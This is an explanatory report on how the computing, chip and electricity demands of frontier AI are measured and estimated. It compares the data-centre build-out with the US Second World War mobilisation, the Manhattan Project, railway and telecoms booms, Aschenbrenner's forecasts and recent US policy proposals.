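# How the computing and energy demands of frontier AI grow, and whether the build-out is an industrial mobilisation

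## How computing, chips and electricity are measured and connected

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. Those companies and their suppliers are building data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Some writers compare the build-out to the American war economy of the 1940s or to the Manhattan Project, while others see a private investment boom or an ordinary technology trend. Which description fits depends largely on how much computing, how many chips and how much power the build-out takes, and on how fast each grows. People quote these amounts in half a dozen easily confused units, so this section explains the units first.

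### Operations and chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a very large body of data. The work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts recent frontier training at about 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, it would take about 400 million years to do that many.

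Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. The abbreviation "FLOPS" can mean either a number of operations or a number of operations per second, and confusing the two can lead to large errors.

A chip's speed also depends on the number format and on whether a shortcut called sparsity is used, so two correct figures for the same chip can differ by a factor of four. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a data-sheet speed of 3.958 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers with sparsity, which most work does not use. Without sparsity, the speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵. It halves again to about 10¹⁵ on the more precise 16-bit numbers, which developers used for most frontier models until recently.

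A chip in a real training run does not reach its rated speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of its rated speed that it does reach is called its utilisation. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the research institute Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives a utilisation of 30–40% for most large training runs.

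Companies buy many kinds of chip, so analysts need a common unit to add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' specifications on paper. When a chip answers users' requests, memory and the links between chips can matter as much as arithmetic, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index that accounts for both.

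Which AI data centre ranks as the largest can depend on the unit used. In Epoch AI's data for late November 2026, the largest by power is Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of computing equipment and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has less power (946 MW) but more computing capacity (1,112,000 H100-equivalents).

### Power and energy

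Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). American data centres of all kinds used 176 TWh in 2023, which EPRI converts to an average of about 20 GW.

Builders size an AI data centre's equipment for the highest load it may have to carry, and Epoch AI puts the average draw at typically 60–80% of that. Average output and capacity also differ on the supply side, where confusing them causes more trouble. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares about 5 GW of American AI demand with "around 500 GW in total power capacity" and gets 1%. But 500 GW is close to the average output of American power stations. EPRI gives their installed capacity as about 1,300 GW, which makes the share 0.4%. Any claim that AI will need some percentage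 of the grid therefore has to specify whether it means average output or installed capacity.

Power figures also depend on which equipment they include. According to EPRI, an H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but it accounts for 1,275 watts in a server, including its share of processors, fans and networking, and about 1,500 watts in a large cluster. A company with 100,000 H100s could therefore accurately report 70 MW, 128 MW or 150 MW. IT power covers only the computing equipment, while facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. It cannot fall below 1, and Google claims an average of 1.1 for its own sites. For the 96 sites in its database, Epoch AI estimates 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

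### Final runs, experiments and inference

The AI industry uses computing mainly for final training runs, research and inference. A final training run produces the model that a company releases. Research includes trial runs, failed experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks.

The final training run takes the smaller part of the computing used to develop a model, though public discussion tends to focus on it. Epoch AI compared final runs with total research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending as they prepared to sell shares. Final runs took a minority of the total at all three companies, and under 25% at each according to Ostrovsky. A developer with that ratio uses at least four times as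 much computing on development as the headline figure for its model, which covers only the final run.

The split of AI's total power demand between uses is less certain. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third. That would make training about half of development, whereas at the three companies it was under a quarter. The wider estimate may count many runs besides the final ones as training. The split also varies a good deal between companies. In 2022, researchers at Facebook reported that 10% of AI power capacity went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to inference.

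Frontier developers are only part of the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. It is therefore hard to infer any one developer's power use from the total power of AI data centres, or that total from the power of one training run.

### From a training run to megawatts

Two formulas connect these quantities:

chips needed = training compute / (seconds of training × speed per chip × utilisation)

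power = chips × watts per chip × site overhead

For example, a hypothetical company wants to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its chips are rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but reach 40% of that in practice. Each chip delivers about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over the run, so the company needs about 145,000 chips.

If each H100 accounts for 1,275 watts in a server and the site overhead is a factor of 1.1, the site needs 1.4 kW per chip, or about 200 MW in total. Over 2,400 hours at full draw, the run uses about 490 gigawatt-hours (0.49 TWh), roughly the annual electricity use of 46,000 average American households.

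At 30% utilisation, the company needs 193,000 chips and 270 MW. At the original utilisation, training the model in 50 days rather than 100 takes twice the chips and twice the power, but the energy stays at 490 gigawatt-hours. A shorter schedule therefore affects the size of the grid connection much more than the electricity bill.

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, offers a rough check. EPRI gives its training compute as about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using at least 100,000 H100s for perhaps 120 days, with a peak power of around 150 MW. With 100,000 chips, the first formula implies that each sustained 39% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, near the top of the usual range. The check may be partly circular, because analysts often estimate a model's training compute from its chips, training time and an assumed utilisation, and may have done so here.

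### Why power grows more slowly than computing

Put the two formulas together and power equals training compute, multiplied by watts per chip and site overhead, divided by duration, chip speed and utilisation. Speed divided by watts is the chip's energy efficiency. If utilisation and site overhead stay about the same from year to year (EPRI found no clear trend in utilisation, and overhead has little room left to fall), then:

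growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in energy efficiency × growth in training duration)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency grows 1.4-fold and training runs stay the same length, power grows 3.2-fold a year. The power used by frontier training runs has historically grown about 2.2-fold a year. Longer runs account for most of the difference. A company that trains for more days can do more computing on the same chips, so it needs less power at any one moment.

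Estimates of how quickly training runs are lengthening depend on which models are counted. EPRI finds growth of 26% a year among notable models since 2010, and about 50% a year among frontier models since 2018. Epoch AI finds 40% a year among frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 30–50%. Durations would have to lengthen by 46% a year to get from 3.2 to exactly 2.2, which is between the two frontier estimates.

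| Growth in training duration per year | Source of the figure | Power growth per year, with compute at 4.5× and efficiency at 1.4× |
|---|---|---|
| none | assumption | 3.2× |
| 1.26× | EPRI, notable models | 2.6× |
| 1.4× | Epoch AI, frontier language models | 2.3× |
| 1.5× | EPRI, frontier models | 2.1× |

EPRI's version of the calculation starts from compute growth of 4 rather than 4.5, uses the 26% figure for duration, and arrives at 2.27. EPRI notes that the sums do not match exactly because the underlying datasets differ. The efficiency figure is also uncertain. The 1.4 comes from nine widely used AI chips, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.6, while a broader set of 47 chips gives 1.26. The identity therefore explains the gap reasonably well, but its results are not reliable to the second decimal place.

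The identity is also purely arithmetic, so it does not show what causes what. If a more efficient chip appears, a company may use less power to train the same model, or use the same power to train a larger one. Duration has the same ambiguity, which matters more because training runs cannot keep getting longer. Once a run lasts many months, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can finish at the same time with a better model. The identity does not show whether power will grow faster or compute will grow more slowly when durations stop growing.

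### How outsiders estimate the figures

Companies seldom publish the numbers that go into these formulas. Chipmakers do not consistently report units sold, many developers no longer disclose the size of their training runs, and AI companies' contracts to rent computing from cloud providers are often secret. Outsiders therefore rely on features of data centres that are hard to hide and on the filings companies are legally required to make.

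Analysts can estimate a data centre's power from satellite images, because AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database explains how its analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They multiply that capacity by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the IT power. To get the power of the whole facility, they multiply IT power by an assumed ratio at peak load, 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. When they know the number of chips, they start from that instead, which is more reliable.

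Local permits are a second source of evidence. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American sites normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, agreed almost exactly with that estimate.

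At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, however, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They caught the mistake because that figure was far too high for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that Epoch AI publishes its method without detailing how to analyse the images, the step at which the Fairwater error arose.

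Epoch AI expects its estimate of a single site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW for the facility power of each building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

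The number of chips can also be estimated from sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides Nvidia's reported revenue among chip types, using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million chips of its Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025, while the model estimated 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the earlier Hopper generation, the model estimated 4.3 million and he gave a total of 4 million, but this is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had raised its assumed Hopper prices partly in response to his totals. Most of the published 90% intervals are wider than these differences, spanning a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Chips may also wait some time to be installed, so sales can overstate the number in use.

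Errors of this size affect estimates of levels more than estimates of growth. When a quantity doubles every year, a factor of 1.4 equals about six months of growth, so an estimate that is wrong by that much dates a milestone about six months too early or too late. The estimated growth rate is still correct if the error stays roughly constant, but a method that misses more sites each year would bias it.

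Incomplete coverage is probably the larger problem for estimating a world total. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its site database covers 46% of the world's working AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Some sites are hard to recognize because the standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Sites under 100 MW are numerous and attract little notice. Outside the United States, the permits that would reveal them are often not online.

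## What wartime mobilisation was, and five tests for recognising one

People who call the AI build-out a mobilisation are usually comparing it to the American war economy of 1940 to 1945. In a wartime mobilisation, a country rapidly shifts a large share of its output to a purpose chosen by the state, which also allocates scarce inputs and pays much of the cost. Economic historians have measured most of these features for the United States, though they still argue about how much the planners in Washington contributed.

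### How much of the economy shifted, and how fast

American military spending was 1% of national product in 1939, 2% in 1940, 11% in 1941, 31% in 1942, and 42% in both 1943 and 1944 (Harrison 1998, *The economics of World War II*). The fastest two-year rise was 31 or 32 percentage points, from 1941 to 1943. The Soviet Union moved faster, shifting 44 points between 1940 and 1942, and Germany went further, spending 70% of its national product on the war by 1943.

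The American economy also grew, and Harrison's figures show real GDP rising by 72% between 1939 and 1944. If war took 45% of GDP in 1944, which is his share at constant prices, the rest of output was only about 4% lower than in 1939. The country had started with a lot of slack. Unemployment fell from 14.6% of the civilian labour force in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944, according to Tassava's history of the war economy for EH.net. A country that began near full employment would have to take much more from civilian uses to reach the same military share.

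Output of finished weapons grew far more than output of the materials used to make them. Between 1939 and 1943, according to Tassava, aircraft output rose 28-fold and munitions output 38-fold, while aluminium output rose less than sixfold and steel output only doubled. The military could therefore get enough steel only if other users went without.

Very little of this happened before the United States entered the war. By December 1941 the country had spent barely 5% of what it would spend on defence, in real terms, from 1940 to the end of the war (Field, 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*). Mobilisation peaked less than two years later, in November 1943.

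### Priorities, metals and cars

The government first tried to direct production with priority ratings. Officials rated each military contract, and manufacturers had to finish the higher-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how this system broke down. Officials had a reason to give every contract the top rating, A-1, because they could not then be blamed for a delay, and main contractors put the same rating on their orders to subcontractors. Soon an A-1 rating did little more than let a manufacturer look for materials. Officials split A-1 into ten grades in November 1941 and later added higher ratings, up to AAA.

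In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears. According to Purcell's *War Production Board* (2021), the board directed about $185 billion of production over its lifetime. Nelson soon let the Army and Navy place orders without the board's prior approval, which left control over materials as its main source of power.

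In November 1942 the board announced its Controlled Materials Plan, a system for rationing steel, copper and aluminium. Seven agencies, including the War Department, the Navy and an office for civilian supplies, told the board how much metal they needed. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency a monthly allotment. Agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed numbered shares down to subcontractors, and the mills filled orders that carried those numbers. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

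Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that this plan came too late to deserve the credit most histories give it for the great rise in weapons output in 1943, and admit that Rockoff had once made the same mistake. Munitions output rose 78% from 1942 to 1943, but monthly figures show that it was already at 86% of its wartime peak in July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Their tests for changes in trend show that output growth in most categories of weapon sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or in 1944. Between those dates, only ammunition sped up again, in February 1943, two months before the plan's trial run. Metal was also no longer very scarce by the time the plan was compulsory. In the third quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had received.

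In their view, much of the coordination happened through the market, and the American gold rush of 1849 may be a better analogy than European central planning. Their evidence is strong against the Controlled Materials Plan but weaker against state direction in general, because the government was still buying the weapons, deciding which orders came first and restricting what civilians could buy.

Cars are the clearest example of that restriction. Tassava explains that many executives did not want to convert their factories, because competitors who kept making civilian goods could take their customers. In 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that carmakers build aircraft, but the companies and many officials turned him down. Once the United States was at war, carmakers stopped making civilian cars and trucks altogether. Ford alone went on to make 8,600 bombers, 278,000 jeeps and 57,000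 aircraft engines, according to EBSCO's *World War II and US economic recovery*. But converting existing factories took time, and the industry contributed little to aircraft production until 1943.

### Who paid for the factories

Firms were also reluctant to build new plants for a war that might end soon or never come. According to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*, the government offered the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright a loan for the entire cost of an engine plant in the summer of 1940. The company would repay the loan only out of the price of engines it sold to the Army and Navy, and would keep the plant afterwards. Curtiss-Wright refused because military orders could stop long before they had paid for the plant, and a legal cap on profits made the arrangement less attractive.

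Clifford Durr, a government lawyer, proposed instead that the state pay for a plant and own it, and that a private company lease and run it, with an option to buy it after the war. The company was responsible for running the plant well, while the state took the risk that nobody would need it in peacetime. The state-owned Defense Plant Corporation used this model for plants that accounted for 96% of American synthetic rubber production, 90% of magnesium and 71% of aircraft and aircraft engines. By the end of the war it owned 10–12% of the country's industrial capacity.

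Private firms also paid for some defence plants. They could cut their taxes by writing off the cost of approved plants within five years, and did so for about $6.5 billion of facilities, roughly a quarter of manufacturing investment just before and during the war. But Field estimates that government-owned plant was equal to 50% of the privately owned stock of manufacturing capital by 1944, up from 8% in 1941.

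The war cost $304 billion in total. Tassava reports that taxes covered $136.8 billion of this and that the government borrowed the rest. The federal deficit reached 27.5% of GDP in 1943, according to VoxEU.

The historian Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that business and government were reluctant and often bitter partners. The government taxed excess profits, cancelled contracts and seized some companies that performed badly or defied union rules. Duncan (2017), reviewing the book, finds its evidence more mixed than its thesis. General Motors and Du Pont, for example, found large tax loopholes, and some companies that lost one contract gained another. Either way, a mobilisation does not require enthusiastic businesses, and the enthusiasm of today's technology companies is poor evidence for or against one.

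### What it did to productivity

Field finds that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war, contrary to the popular story that the war taught industry to produce far more efficiently. He measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. It rose by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948. His earlier article, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), puts the wartime fall, from 1941 to 1945, at 5.1% a year.

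His main explanation is that factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and then switch back. Shortages made this worse, because firms hoarded materials and production kept stopping and starting. Workers did get better at making each product, but most of what they learned was of little use once the country stopped making bombers and tanks.

Field acknowledges that the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced, and wartime output is hard to measure. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was also three times as good, the higher price was not inflation, and output rose a great deal. If it was only twice as good, some of the increase was inflation, and productivity looks worse. There was no civilian market for bombers to settle the question, and government statisticians at the time assumed that munitions prices were flat.

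The comparison between 1941 and 1948 largely avoids this problem, because Field treats both as peacetime years. Output per hour of work hardly changed over those seven years. Productivity fell in his calculation because the stock of manufacturing capital grew by 6.75% a year, and much of the new equipment was too specialised to be useful in peacetime. The fall therefore reflects equipment that was no longer useful more than any loss of competence among workers or managers.

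Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepts the finding but thinks the war may have had a lasting benefit that is harder to measure, by making engineers more confident and companies more willing to fund their work. His evidence is the patent record of his father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board and filed 0.5 successful patents a year during the war and 1.8 a year afterwards. Rockoff thinks the main reason for the increase is probably the growth of his father's employer.

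He also concludes that if there was no production miracle, only hard work and a great deal of spending by the United States, then a government could do the same again for another purpose, and he has renewable energy in mind. On this reading, mobilisation is a way to get large quantities of particular things quickly, but not cheaply.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a small part of the mobilisation. Tassava calls it an anomaly in the wider war economy. It employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, compared with $3 billion for the programme to build the B-29. The Army set up whole towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*.

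*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost as 0.4% of GDP. NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo Moon programme was 0.8%. Those shares of 2025 US GDP would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Comparing cumulative costs with annual GDP inflates the figure. Dividing the Manhattan Project's total cost by 1945 GDP gives 0.9%, more than twice the annual peak.

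Both programmes could go to the front of the queue for materials. The Manhattan Project had the AAA priority rating, and in 1962 President Kennedy gave Apollo the later equivalent, DX. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still gives presidents this kind of power. A top rating works well for one small programme, because other users can wait without much harm, but it worked badly across the war economy, where nearly every contract was arguably urgent.

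The uranium plants at Oak Ridge plausibly used around 1% of American electricity. The figure given in many popular accounts, a seventh, is almost certainly wrong. The country generated about 270 TWh in 1945, and a seventh of that would be 39 TWh, more than three times the output of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the large public utility that served the region. A 1% share is still a lot for one site, but it did not require rationing the nation's power.

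### Railways and telecoms

Private investors have also paid for very large construction booms. In Britain in the 1840s, railway companies raised money from shareholders, while Parliament approved each line and let the companies buy the land they needed. Spending peaked in 1847 at roughly 7% of national output. Share prices had started falling in 1845, and many investors lost heavily, but most of the finished lines kept carrying trains.

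American railways relied more on bonds. Railway spending probably reached several per cent of output in the busiest years of the 1870s and 1880s. The government gave land to many companies and lent money for the first transcontinental line. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed while financing another line, the Northern Pacific, and set off a financial panic.

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies issued shares and borrowed money to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that came later than they expected. Their investment peaked in 2000 at roughly 1% of GDP. Many of the companies then failed, including WorldCom in 2002, and much of the cable sat unused for years. All these shares of GDP are annual, like Harrison's, but rougher.

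### The five tests

These cases suggest five questions to ask of any build-out that people call a mobilisation.

- **Scale:** what share of national output does it take in its peak year?
- **Speed:** how quickly does that share rise?
- **Conversion:** do existing factories and workers stop making civilian goods? New capacity built alongside the old does not count.
- **State direction:** does the government decide what gets made and who gets scarce inputs? Permits and ordinary purchases fall well short of this.
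- **State finance:** does public money pay for the plants, and does the public take the loss if nobody needs them later?

No single test is enough. The British railways would be a better example of mobilisation than the Manhattan Project if scale were the only test. Apollo would count if the only tests were state direction and finance, although most of the American economy carried on as before. Speed is probably the weakest test, since private investors can also move fast when they expect large profits. Conversion is the hardest test, and the war economy is the only one of these cases that clearly passes it.

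| Case | Scale, peak year | Speed | Conversion | State direction | State finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US war economy, 1940–45 | 42% of national product | 31–32 points in two years | Extensive, including the whole car industry | Strong: priority ratings, metal rationing, limits on civilian goods | Taxes and public borrowing; many state-owned plants |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% of GDP | Three main sites in under two years | Little | Complete within the project | Complete |
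| Apollo | 0.8% of GDP (all of NASA) | Eight years from announcement to Moon landing | Little | Complete within the programme | Complete |
| British railways, 1840s | Roughly 7% of output | A few years | None | Approval of each line | Very little |
| American railways, 1870s–80s | Probably several per cent of output | Repeated waves over decades | None | Limited | Partial: land and some loans |
| US telecoms, late 1990s | Roughly 1% of GDP | About five years | None | Ordinary regulation | Very little |

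## The case that frontier AI is an industrial mobilisation

People who call the AI build-out a mobilisation may mean that it is very large, that rivalry with China makes it urgent, or that the state should direct it or soon will. A writer can make any one of these claims without the others, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes all three. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, one of a series of essays he published in June 2024, he explained how he expected AI revenue to lead to an "industrial mobilization" of chip factories and power stations.

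### From revenue to power stations

Aschenbrenner began with OpenAI's revenue, which had reportedly doubled in six months, from an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach about $10 billion by early 2025. He then extended the same growth "very naively" and projected that a company like Google or Microsoft would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. (Growing tenfold at that pace takes about 20 months, so the date should be autumn 2026.) He thought $100 billion was within reach because about 350 million people pay for Microsoft Office. If a third of them bought an AI add-on at $100 a month, it would bring in about $140 billion a year.

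Companies would invest ahead of this revenue. A model starts earning money long after the chips for it are ordered, so each order is a bet that the next model will pay off as the last one did. Aschenbrenner expected the bets to keep paying off and worldwide AI investment to double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to over $1 trillion in 2027 and about $8 trillion in 2030. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. He took the growth rate from two figures for one young company and applied it to far larger firms. Companies could also decide against the next order if one generation of models failed to pay off.

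He expected the largest training clusters, the groups of linked chips on which developers train a single model, to grow faster than total investment. Training compute had been growing about 3.2-fold a year. He extended that trend from the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, and called the results back-of-the-envelope calculations.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison for the power |
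|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

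The largest sites of late 2026, with about 1 GW and roughly a million H100-equivalents, are close to his forecast for that year. The figures for 2030 depend much more on how quickly chips improve. The GPT-4 estimate implies a cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, so 100 million would cost $5 trillion. For a cluster of that size to cost $1 trillion, the cost of computing would have to fall fivefold, which would take between five and six years at the 35% annual improvement he suggested.

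Aschenbrenner allowed for much less progress in energy efficiency, and used 1 kW per H100-equivalent throughout. That fits the largest sites of late 2026, where the figure is between 0.85 and 1.3 kW. But if chips keep becoming 1.4 times as efficient each year, 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 26 GW in 2030. Aschenbrenner answered that companies would use any unexpected saving to do more computing with the same power. This is plausible if power limits them, but less so if money does, because the extra chips would cost trillions of dollars.

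Aschenbrenner thought a $100 billion cluster would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. The largest, a trillion-dollar cluster, was for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, or for AGI if that proved harder than he expected.

He thought power was the main limit on supply, and natural gas the fastest solution. He calculated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in less than a year. Building enough turbines would be harder, but he thought it could be done for about $100 billion. For chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would have to build dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each. Memory and packaging would also need large investments, and the total could exceed $1 trillion. In 2024 AI used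 less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production. He estimated that by 2028 it would need as much as TSMC's entire advanced output in 2024, nearly half of which went into smartphones.

Aschenbrenner argued that spending $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP, would be dramatic but not unprecedented. His examples include American borrowing of more than 60% of GDP in the Second World War and British railway investment in the 1840s, which over the decade added up to about 40% of one year's GDP. The railway investment averaged about 4% of GDP a year, so private investors have funded a build-out this large relative to the economy before.

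### A government project

In a later essay of the series, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might form a joint venture with cloud companies and AI developers, and deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but he did not expect literal nationalisation. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The head of the project would have to put the economy on a "wartime footing" to make hundreds of millions of chips.

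He expected this to happen suddenly, once officials saw how close AGI was. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the full effort to build one began only in December 1941. In March 2020, Congress went from ignoring Covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP within weeks. Both examples show that a government can move quickly once convinced of a threat. They are weaker evidence that it will be convinced of this one, since pandemic deaths are much harder to dispute than a forecast about AI.

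Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "descriptive", meaning that he expects a government project whether people want one or not. He also thinks such a project is the only sane option. In his view, private companies cannot protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and their chief executives should not control something so powerful. He doubts that competing start-ups would slow down when safety required it. These reasons for state control have little to do with whether companies can build enough data centres, so rapid private construction would not count against them. He had argued in the essay on clusters that American business could build the data centres if the government relaxed its permitting and environmental rules.

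Much of this urgency comes from rivalry with China. "The free world's very survival will be at stake," he wrote in an outline of the series published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). He has founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gives him a financial interest in the subject.

### The comparison in Washington

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner gave the idea a wide audience, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project could succeed or fail. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, put the idea first among the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring"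 AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

They proposed two main measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them, though the recommendation doesn't specify how much. The defence secretary would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the top priority under the Defense Production Act. Private companies would do the work, while the state would pay at least part of the cost and put their orders first.

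The DX rating may be harder to use here than it was for Apollo, because AI companies already spend several times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. A rating that covered chips, transformers and turbines for all these companies could lose its value, as A-1 did in the early 1940s. The Commission could avoid this by limiting the rating to one project, but the Commission's wording is much broader.

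The evidence for urgency was also fairly general. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission as calling the US and China "neck and neck" across critical and emerging technologies, with each ahead in some of them. That is a reason to worry about competition, but it does not show that China was racing to build AGI in particular. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, found that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China but had little interest in regulating the AI industry, so politicians can accept that the race is urgent and still want companies to run it.

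USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November 2026, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The rule would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. It would apply only to exports to China, but it is closer to the wartime rationing of metals than a funding programme is, because it is meant to save chip capacity for the nation's own use. Radio Free Asia's summary does not mention an AGI programme, but it covers only some of the 30 recommendations.

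Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used the Manhattan Project comparison more loosely. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said at Oak Ridge in February 2025, at a session where more than 1,000 Department of Energy scientists worked with OpenAI employees (*Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, 2025). In April he called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project", as the department offered land to data centre developers. *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) describes sites with existing energy infrastructure and the possibility of faster permits, where the department hoped data centres would be running by the end of 2027. Wright repeated the phrase in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. In the 1940s the government paid for the plants at Oak Ridge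 and decided what they made, whereas under Wright's plan it mainly leases land to developers.

President Trump's November executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reports that members of the administration also compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. But the order does not provide funding on the Manhattan Project's scale, and it makes the mission subject to available appropriations. It tells the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The platform might be valuable for science, but the order gives the government no control over the data centres that companies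 are building.

### Contracts and soldiers

Benson Pham, who founded a student chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, also thinks the Genesis Mission falls short. In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, he proposes an arsenal for AGI modelled on the contracts of the 1940s. He points out that Roosevelt left Detroit's factories under private ownership. The government put business executives in charge of production, paid for plants that private companies ran, and guaranteed to buy what they made.

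Pham believes AGI needs a similar partnership because some problems are too large for any one company. A data centre may wait up to seven years for a grid connection in some places, and new transmission lines need approval from several authorities. A company's expected profit also doesn't include the benefit to the country of staying ahead of China. He wants an industry-led consortium, with a majority of private members on its board, to coordinate this work and share the cost with the government. To guard against companies capturing the consortium, he would require competitive bidding, independent audits and a new vote of Congress every five years.

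Pham's history leaves out much of what the government forced on industry, such as the halt to civilian car production and the rationing of metals. He also writes that the private sector keeps ownership in these partnerships, but the government owned many of the most important wartime plants.

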